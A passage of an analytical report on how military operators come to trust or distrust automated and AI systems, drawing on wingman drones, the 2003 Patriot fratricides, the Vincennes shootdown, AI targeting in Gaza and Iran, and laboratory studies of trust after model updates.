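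Roff and Danks's argument is mainly about how much a weapon decides and how varied its surroundings are. The slides of their talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, explicitly distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning, so a program with frozen parameters could meet their description. Learning in service would make trust harder, because it would make the system's past record weaker evidence of how it will behave and could change the dispositions that soldiers had come to know. Nor would learning by itself make the system easier to understand. These points about learning extend Roff and Danks's argument.

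The pilot interviews support part of this argument. A good record could settle most of the worries about air collision avoidance, such as unwanted swerves and broken data links. With the wingman, pilots also asked who would make the hard decisions and who would be accountable for them, questions that no number of successful flights can fully answer. Lushenko's survey offers little evidence on this, since he defines trust as using a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, the kind of trust that Roff and Danks consider insufficient.

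Workload, the pilots' top concern, doesn't fit either category. A pilot could know a wingman's record and understand its priorities perfectly and still have no time to give it orders. Understanding would not eliminate the workload but might reduce it, since a pilot who knows what the wingman will do can check on it less often.

The two attitudes are also less distinct than the argument needs, because knowing what an agent cares about is one way of predicting what it will do. The researchers who interviewed the pilots proposed that pilots learn how a system sets and ranks its goals, then train with it in demanding situations, so that they could more easily foresee, or at least understand, its response to something new. The three ranked design rules of Auto-GCAS are a simple example. A pilot who knew that avoiding nuisance ranked above avoiding the ground could work out that the system would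 act late. The pilot could do this without crediting the software with values, as long as the designers stated its priorities and the software kept to them.

That would be much harder for a wingman. A statement such as "protect the crewed aircraft first" leaves open whether the wingman will turn left or right, fire or wait. If the wingman learns its tactics from data, engineers may also struggle to show that it follows the stated priorities in every case. Still, the idea suggests that an update that changes a wingman's tactics but keeps its priorities might reduce pilots' trust less than one that changes what it protects first. None of the studies here tested this.

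### Separating the possible causes

Compared with a collision-avoidance system, an autonomous wingman is newer and has wider authority, and it is harder to say who is responsible for its mistakes. It may also carry weapons, and it may learn or receive frequent updates. Any of these differences could explain a pilot's reluctance to fly with it.

| System | What the machine decides | Lethal use | Operators' experience at the time | Learning in service |
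|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air collision avoidance | When to swerve | None | Flight tests only | Not described |
| Autonomous wingman | How to carry out orders | Possible | None | Not described |
| Reaper | Very little | Yes | Years of combat use | None |
| Lushenko's imaginary systems | Varied | Varied | None | Not varied |

Nobody in these studies compared a system that learns with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so the studies can't show whether operators dislike a system's learning.

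Lethal use strengthened the officers' dislike of full autonomy but doesn't fully explain it, because Lushenko varied purpose and autonomy independently. The effect of accountability is harder to isolate because taking the human out of a decision also removes the obvious person to blame. One officer in the survey connected autonomy with accountability, wanting more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

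F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS, which acts without their permission, so that alone doesn't seem to put pilots off. They may be more hesitant about an autonomous wingman because it makes a wider range of choices, which are harder to check. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, makes a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He argues that when AI has a narrow use, people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can catch its mistakes, but they lose that intuition in a more complex setting.

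A fairly cheap experiment could separate the effect of learning from that of a machine's other features. Researchers could describe the same wingman, with the same weapons and authority, to two groups of pilots, telling one group that its software is locked and the other that it retrains after every sortie. Or they could add learning to Lushenko's survey as a tenth feature. Either study would measure only opinions, but it would show how learning itself affects them.

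### Drone wingmen and AI agents in 2026

The US Air Force has ordered two models of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly as wingmen alongside its fighters. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of one in flight for the first time. A month later, Stassis (2026) described in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* how several of them flew together and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI.

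Workload is still a problem. On 1 December 2026, Cropsey warned that the service could be "drowning people in the data" once it connects pilots to these aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, adds that people have suggested anything from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. If each drone needed ten seconds of the pilot's attention every minute, three would take up half of the pilot's time and eight would need 80 seconds of every minute. Cropsey wants the decisions left to the pilot to be simple and intuitive. That will probably mean leaving more of the other decisions to the machine, so trying to reduce workload, the pilots' main objection in the interviews, could strengthen their objection to the lack of a human decision maker.

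Air Force planners are also considering AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. One writer in *War on the Rocks* proposes giving agents a commander's intent, the statement of purpose that lets human subordinates improvise when a plan fails. This is close to what Roff and Danks think is missing, although an agent given one won't necessarily act on it as a good officer would.

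Vendors tend to describe trust more simply. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, told a conference that operators need to know a counter-drone weapon will work when they have only seconds to react. He expects humans to approve actions at first and eventually to start the process and stay out of it. Epirus sells such weapons, and shooting down drones is a narrower job than flying as a wingman, so his optimism may not carry over.

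Political leaders have sent mixed messages. In May 2026, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI, according to *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (Stassis, 2026). Two months later, Frank Kendall, who ran the Air Force under President Biden, said "Let the AI do it", according to the title of another article by Stassis.

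 The article, Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports that he was comparing machines with human operators.

Kendall expects trust in the drones to come from experience, saying in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) that "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time." He considers simulators with human pilots the best tool because they allow many more trials than real flights. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a US Navy tactics instructor puts more weight on real flying and argues that naval aviators must be able to trust a drone as much as a human wingman.

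Software changes can quickly make either kind of experience outdated. Kendall recalled flying in an AI-modified F-16 whose testers could run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day.

Some of the pilots closest to the drones are enthusiastic. According to C4ISRNET, Kendall asked a crew developing tactics for the drones why there wasn't more resistance, and a young fighter pilot answered, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives." Kendall added that in simulations, pilots with drones were beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. These crews had chosen or been given the job of making the drones work, so they may be more positive than the average squadron. But pilots can see the benefit they expect for themselves, as they can with Auto-GCAS, and that benefit doesn't depend on the machine staying the same.

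Kendall's worry is that the Air Force will treat early setbacks in large exercises as an excuse to retreat.

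## Misplaced trust and misplaced doubt in combat systems

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews put too much trust in a system that followed fixed rules, the opposite of the mistake Kendall fears. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

### Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer uses rules that engineers wrote to classify whatever the radar detects. The Army has upgraded Patriot several times, but the software doesn't learn, so it is fixed automation in the same slightly loose sense as Auto-GCAS. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

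*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode was a poor fit because Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one aircraft or missile for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its mind after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

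In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

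One criterion was the lack of a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio challenges. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the missile battery hadn't loaded it.

The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard a Tornado. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path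 changed.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been right, and the crew had little reason to think it was wrong. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms.

After this shootdown, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. According to Hawley, this precaution failed after radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

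The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten. His mental model of the system was wrong, and he could have made this error without greatly trusting the computer's classification. He may well have wanted to check the track himself before anyone fired.

### A rare error that was still too common

US Patriot units fired on 11 tracks during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, which were shot down, so 18% of engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties. About one sortie in 20,500 ended in a Patriot shootdown. As with the alarm for rare faults, real threats were so rare that even a low error rate was too high.

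The board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the Iraqi missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths. However, the board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also blamed poor IFF performance and weak links between air-defence systems.

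Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts more weight on the Army's attitude to the machine. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training didn't cover it. After the apparent success of 1991, the organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

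Patriot's misclassifications were also a persistent problem, and testers had seen them years before the war. This complicates the argument from Auto-GCAS that constant behaviour lets users learn a system's faults and warn each other. Constant rules keep such knowledge useful for longer, but somebody still has to pass it on. F-16 pilots did this informally, but Patriot crews had few real engagements to talk about, and Hawley says Army personnel practices moved them on before they became truly proficient.

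Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 without effect. But the British inquiry also listed firing doctrine and training, together, as one of eight factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss. The other seven are a reason not to treat excessive trust as the whole explanation. A working IFF reply, for example, would have prevented the shootdown however much the crew trusted the system.

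Telling operators to be more sceptical would not have been enough either. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. In 2017 he reported that crews still made similar errors in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as expected.

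### What the Vincennes crew overlooked

The US Navy's Aegis system combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft and display information about them. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The airliner left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people.

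*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support this account. In his endorsement of the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. People had to do that from the data, and the data were much better than the crew's interpretation of them.

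| | What the captain heard | What the ship's recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | The code assigned to the airliner by the control tower |
| Altitude | Falling | Rising steadily, to about 13,500 feet |
| Route | Off its flight path and moving to attack | Inside its airway, a few miles from the centre line |

The first mistake involved the transponder, the device on an aircraft that answers identification signals. An operator challenged the aircraft from a separate console and had to move the console's search area by hand to follow it. He had set the search area over the airfield, so the console may have picked up a military aircraft there. It showed the F-14 code only once, but he announced an F-14 and the crew kept that identification. The crew had been warned about F-14s at Bandar Abbas and about possible attacks that weekend.

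Later, the tactical information coordinator, who was following the track, repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The large shared screens could not show altitude in real time. The captain's chief air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed on the report because he trusted the people who gave it. The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

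The inquiry's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive information that doesn't fit. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, instead says that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet descending towards a carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer correctly described the jet rather than the airliner.

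Aegis was a fixed system, but if Cox is right, it contributed to the error by doing something its crew did not follow. Fixed rules can still surprise people who don't know them all or lose track of them in a fight. But a reused number doesn't easily explain why the coordinator repeated his report with the airliner's altitude in front of him, or why the adviser didn't check. Both explanations may be partly true.

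It is also uncertain whether an accurate altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that this alone would have changed the outcome, since the aircraft was approaching the ship and not answering warnings. But Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

The crew of the Vincennes made too little use of Aegis, relying on their colleagues' voices instead of the numbers on their consoles. They do not seem to have distrusted the system, so "algorithm aversion" is a poor description of what went wrong. That same morning, David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, made almost the reverse mistake by expecting too much of Aegis. According to Cox, he saw the aircraft climbing, detected no emissions typical of an F-14, and judged that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more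 advanced radar, had a better picture.

### AI targeting support in Gaza

Neither Patriot nor Aegis was trained on data. If operators generally hesitate to trust systems that are, they should hesitate when AI suggests targets. The best-known example of such AI is its use in the war in Gaza, but many claims about that use are disputed.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used the Gospel, a program that suggests buildings as targets, and Lavender, which flags people as suspected militants. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover notes that the IDF did not deny that Lavender exists. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, published by +972 Magazine, the outlet that made the main allegations, says that these are not fully autonomous weapons. People approve the strikes, and the dispute is over how carefully they check the programs' suggestions.

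The allegations come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the characteristics of militants. Its list reportedly included up to 37,000 people at one point, and officers knew that it was only about 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify these accounts. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes Abraham's report that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not have to check thoroughly why people were listed. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

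The IDF disputes this account, saying that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the IDF also denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who belongs to a militant group. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, also think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

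These accounts are partly compatible. An army can require independent checks that some officers skip, and people can spend 20 seconds on a final approval after others have spent longer on the intelligence. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) tries to reconcile the two sides by treating the programs as search tools. They could provide a useful starting point, but that depends on whether enough analysts then examine each suggestion.

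If the officers' accounts are accurate, they relied heavily on Lavender, a learned system whose errors they knew about. A list of 37,000 names that is 90% accurate would contain about 3,700 wrong ones. Because the officers knew about the errors and their commanders had decided the error rate was acceptable, this would not be a simple case of automation bias. If the IDF's account is accurate, the system's suggestions had much less influence. Neither account describes officers holding back because the software had learned its rules from data.

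### AI targeting support in the war with Iran

The United States' wide use of AI against Iran in 2026 is less disputed. Kahn and colleagues say Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Before the war, 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

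Kane and Chaudhry reported roughly 1,000 targets for the first day, or one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to check each target, because many can work at once and some of the intelligence may have been prepared long before. The figure shows how much Central Command relied on the system, but not how critically its officers read the output.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over targeting decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The official American position is that humans remain responsible, and Kahn and colleagues point to national policies meant to ensure human oversight of the use of force. Such a policy can guarantee that someone approves a strike without guaranteeing that the person has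 time to find a mistake. Judging whether officers were catching errors would require knowing how often Maven was wrong and how often they overruled it.

Maven's heavy use is still evidence against a simple version of the expected pattern, because the command used its versioned models at large scale in a major war. But a command's decision to use a system is weak evidence of how its staff feel about it. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that people who express distrust of AI often rely on it too much when they use it. Their main examples, though, are drivers of partly automated cars, who choose for themselves whether to switch the system on.

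### Testing cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course to take part in an experiment, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn.

That 2022 survey covered 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. For the comparison, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

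Each participant decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In five easier rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer.

Participants gave a first answer and then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied three things:

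- whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the advice was right or wrong

These combinations gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The researchers recorded automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, and algorithm aversion when the algorithm was right but the participant did not switch to its answer. Both measures use only the easier rounds.

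| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the algorithm. The gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and practice scores. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than humans.

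The aversion figures, at almost half, probably overstate how often people rejected good advice. Judging by the counts, they appear to include rounds in which a participant had already given the right answer and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The similar rates therefore don't show that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms.

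The cadets' lower automation bias also has more than one possible explanation. They changed their answers less often than the public in every condition, so they may have been more stubborn rather than better at spotting bad advice. If half the advice was wrong, as the design implies, stubbornness would have helped, because anyone who could see the answer would do best to ignore the adviser. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same habit could make their answers worse.

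However, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst made no statistically significant difference. Members of the public in the comparison group responded to neither the testing nor the type of adviser.

*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that West Point's training may explain the results, but the experiment included no training. The cadets were also more likely than the public respondents to be male and to study science or engineering, all of them attended an American academy, and they took the survey three years later. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz said their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". In the earlier nine-country survey, people with a little knowledge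 of AI resembled overconfident beginners, so a short course might not have the same benefit as several years at West Point.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about adaptive systems is that it varied who the adviser was and how well tested it was, but not whether it learned. The phrase about an adviser still "being trained" comes closest, but the researchers also used it for human analysts, and it combines continuing change with a lack of testing. A cadet who doubts an unfinished product might happily use one that keeps learning after it has passed its tests. Laboratory work on advisers that learn is a better guide to trust in such systems.

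### When the kind of system matters less

These cases do not rule out that constancy affects trust. Patriot fits the claim that crews rely on fixed systems, but it undermines the assumption that this reliance is well founded. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators have little reason to keep checking a machine that is consistently right, so steady performance may help produce the trust that is dangerous when the machine fails.

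The Vincennes and the AI targeting programs fit the pattern less easily. The Vincennes crew failed to use correct information from a fixed system, and commands in two wars have used learned systems extensively. In each case, the circumstances explain more than whether the software could change does. Crews had little time, they acted on what their training and intelligence had led them to expect, and their commanders set the rules for when to fire or how much checking was enough.

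Time pressure may be an especially important difference between these situations and most studies of attitudes. The officers in Lushenko's survey could consider how autonomous an imaginary weapon was before they rated it. A Patriot crew with one minute left could not investigate how the classification rules worked, and could not have investigated a neural network either. Hesitation about learning systems may therefore have more effect on which machines an armed force buys and what it permits them to do than on what a crew does during an attack.

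These examples are limited evidence. Patriot and the Vincennes are famous because they went wrong, and nobody recorded the many times crews used the same systems sensibly. There is also no case in which one crew used a fixed system and another used a learning system against the same threat. A Patriot crew might have hesitated longer over software that retrained itself every night, and the delay might have saved the Tornado.

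The aftermath of the second Patriot shootdown shows how much reliance on a machine can change when the machine does not. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence, and required them to get its specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

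## How trust and team performance respond when a machine changes

After the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, its nine successful engagements did little to preserve trust in it. Failures also affect trust more than successes do in laboratory studies, where nobody gets hurt. A change that makes a machine better overall can therefore still reduce trust, because it usually brings some new mistakes.

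### Trust falls faster than it rises

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured this imbalance one decision at a time. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested them on 40 pairs in which only one picture had appeared before. Participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each pair, participants learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

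Trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after the aid gave a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one, depending on what the participant had answered. It fell most when participants gave up a correct answer to follow the aid, and rose most when following the aid saved them from a mistake. Expert crews make fewer mistakes for an aid to correct, so they may come to trust it more slowly than novices.

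Yang and colleagues also describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The participants' trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults.

A simple rule captures the main result. Suppose an operator's trust rises by 1.5 points after each correct recommendation and falls by 4.5 after each wrong one. Both steps are within the ranges that Yang and colleagues measured. Here is what happens to an operator who starts at 60 and receives ten recommendations, two of them wrong:

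| Recommendation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trust afterwards | 61.5 | 63 | 64.5 | 60 | 61.5 | 63 | 64.5 | 66 | 61.5 | 63 |

One mistake lowers trust as much as three correct answers raise it, so trust stays level on average if the aid is right 75% of the time. Over 40 recommendations, the rule would take this operator's trust from 60 to 48 with a 70% reliable aid, to 72 with an 80% reliable one and to 96 with a 90% reliable one. Participants in the experiment finished at about 57, 74 and 82, so the rule ranks the three aids correctly but exaggerates the differences between them.

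The starting point of 60 is an assumption. A different starting point would raise or lower all three results by the same amount, unless trust reached 0 or 100.

The rule exaggerates partly because its steps never shrink. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) lists three regularities from earlier experiments: trust depends heavily on its previous level, failures affect it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as people keep using the same machine. The paper models trust with a Beta distribution, whose mean behaves like a weighted success rate.

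Suppose each failure counts three times as much as a success. Trust is then the number of successes divided by the sum of the successes and three times the failures. A novice who has seen nine successes and one failure has a trust of 75%, and so does a veteran who has seen 90 successes and 10 failures. After one more failure, the novice's trust drops to 60%, but the veteran's only drops to 73%.

The veteran's steady trust makes sense if the machine stays the same. But after an update, most of the veteran's evidence is about the old version. If the model is right, the most experienced operators will be the slowest to adjust to a new release, whether it is better or worse.

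People's reported beliefs also change less smoothly than either formula suggests. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) re-analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants saw whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate stayed the same in 67.3% of cases. When it did change, it changed by about the amount a standard statistical rule would give.

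Biswas and colleagues caution that people may give the same estimate despite a small change of mind, or because they rounded. Still, a crew that reports the same trust before and after an update may not yet have taken the update into account.

### Improvement that users can't see

All of this assumes that operators can tell whether the machine was right. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University in Canada tested what happens when they can't, in research partly funded by the country's Department of National Defence.

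In the lab's first experiment, 98 people judged whether images had more blue or more orange squares. The split was 51 to 49 and each image appeared for only 1.2 seconds, so participants had good reason to use the automated recommendation they saw beforehand. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but they never found out which answers were correct.

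Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid was getting worse, trust started high and declined after a delay. People whose aid was improving kept losing trust in it even after it had become perfect. Their own answers became more accurate as the aid improved, though, so they probably still followed it some of the time, which is another case where reliance did not match trust.

The simple rule predicts that trust would recover, because a perfect aid adds 1.5 points on every trial. But participants could credit the aid with a correct answer only if they recognised the answer as correct, which was hard with a 51 to 49 split. The lab suggests that people who start with a poor aid learn to prefer their own judgement and stop checking what the aid recommends, so they can't notice that it has improved.

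In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was 70% reliable and became perfect halfway through. Their trust rose over the first four of six blocks and then levelled off. This suggests a machine needs to be reasonably reliable when people first use it. However, the lab recruited this group separately rather than randomly assigning people to the two starting levels. The group also trusted its 70% aid less in the first block than the earlier group had trusted its 50% aid, which is hard to explain by first impressions.

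Even in the second experiment, people got only 80–85% of answers right, although they could have scored 100% in the later blocks by following every recommendation. Their trust in the improved aid rose, but they still did not use it fully.

### Improvement that users can see

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, obtained a more encouraging result by showing people the correct answers. They asked 452 online participants to forecast the number of calls to a call centre, first in eight practice rounds and then in a final round that determined a bonus. Some participants practised alone and received advice only in the final round. Others saw an adviser's forecast in every practice round, followed by the true number of calls.

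The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". The error in its practice forecasts either stayed fairly steady at 4.5–6.3% or fell from 12.0% at the start to about 4.5% at the end.

Berger and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first estimates 5,000 calls, sees a forecast of 5,400 and settles on 5,300 has moved 300 of the 400 calls, a weight of 75%.

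| Adviser | Not seen in practice | Seen making steady errors | Seen improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

Software that made steady errors had little more than half the influence of software that people hadn't seen in practice. When the errors shrank, the software recovered about two-thirds of the lost influence. Yet the improving software had a larger average error than the steady software (6.3% against 5.5%) and was no more accurate in the last practice round. Participants seem to have given it more weight because it was improving.

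This experiment comes closest of these to testing whether learning itself puts people off, and it suggests that learning need not do so. But Berger and colleagues introduced the steady and the improving software in the same way, so participants saw a program get better without being told that it was changing its own parameters. Software that improved with each new release could produce the same pattern. The program also improved smoothly, without getting worse at anything it had previously done well.

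The difference in feedback probably explains much of the conflict with the Dalhousie results. Starting accuracy may explain some of the rest, because a forecast that is 12% off is still useful, while a 50% reliable aid in a two-choice task is no better than guessing.

Neither experiment involved serious stakes. Berger and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of up to twice their base payment for an online task, and in the Dalhousie study the advertised bonus was five Canadian dollars. Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong, so early mistakes may damage trust more where the consequences are severe. F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS after its early errors, but those errors were mostly a nuisance, and a video showed everyone what the system could do. A weapon that hit friendly troops while it was still learning might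 not be used long enough for operators to see it improve.

### More accurate alone, less accurate with its operator

An update can also mislead an operator whose overall trust in a machine is about right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor continues to rely on it for these patients when she should now be careful.

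Suppose the old version of a machine is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the operator knows which 20 it gets wrong and handles those correctly, so together they get all 100 right. The new version is right on 90 cases, including all 20 of the old failures, but it fails on ten of the 80 that the old version got right. An operator who still has the old mental model will follow the new version on all 80 and get ten wrong.

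| | Old version | New version, old mental model | New version, updated mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when following the system | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 90 of 90 |
| Right when deciding alone | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Team score | 100 | 90 | 100 |

The last column applies only if the operator can learn to recognise and handle the ten new failures. Until then, the team does no better than the machine alone, despite the operator's knowledge of the old system.

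An operator who knew nothing about the system's weaknesses and followed every recommendation would go from 80 correct answers to 90, but the same update harms an operator who had learned all those weaknesses. Trust ratings could easily fail to show this harm. Under the simple rule, trust rises faster with a machine that is right 90% of the time than with one that is right 80%, so the careful operator could report more trust while making more mistakes.

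Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 70/80, or 87.5%. If the new version had kept all 80 and added ten more, compatibility would have been 100%, and the team would still have scored 100 without the operator relearning anything. The operator would have gained only by noticing that ten cases no longer needed attention.

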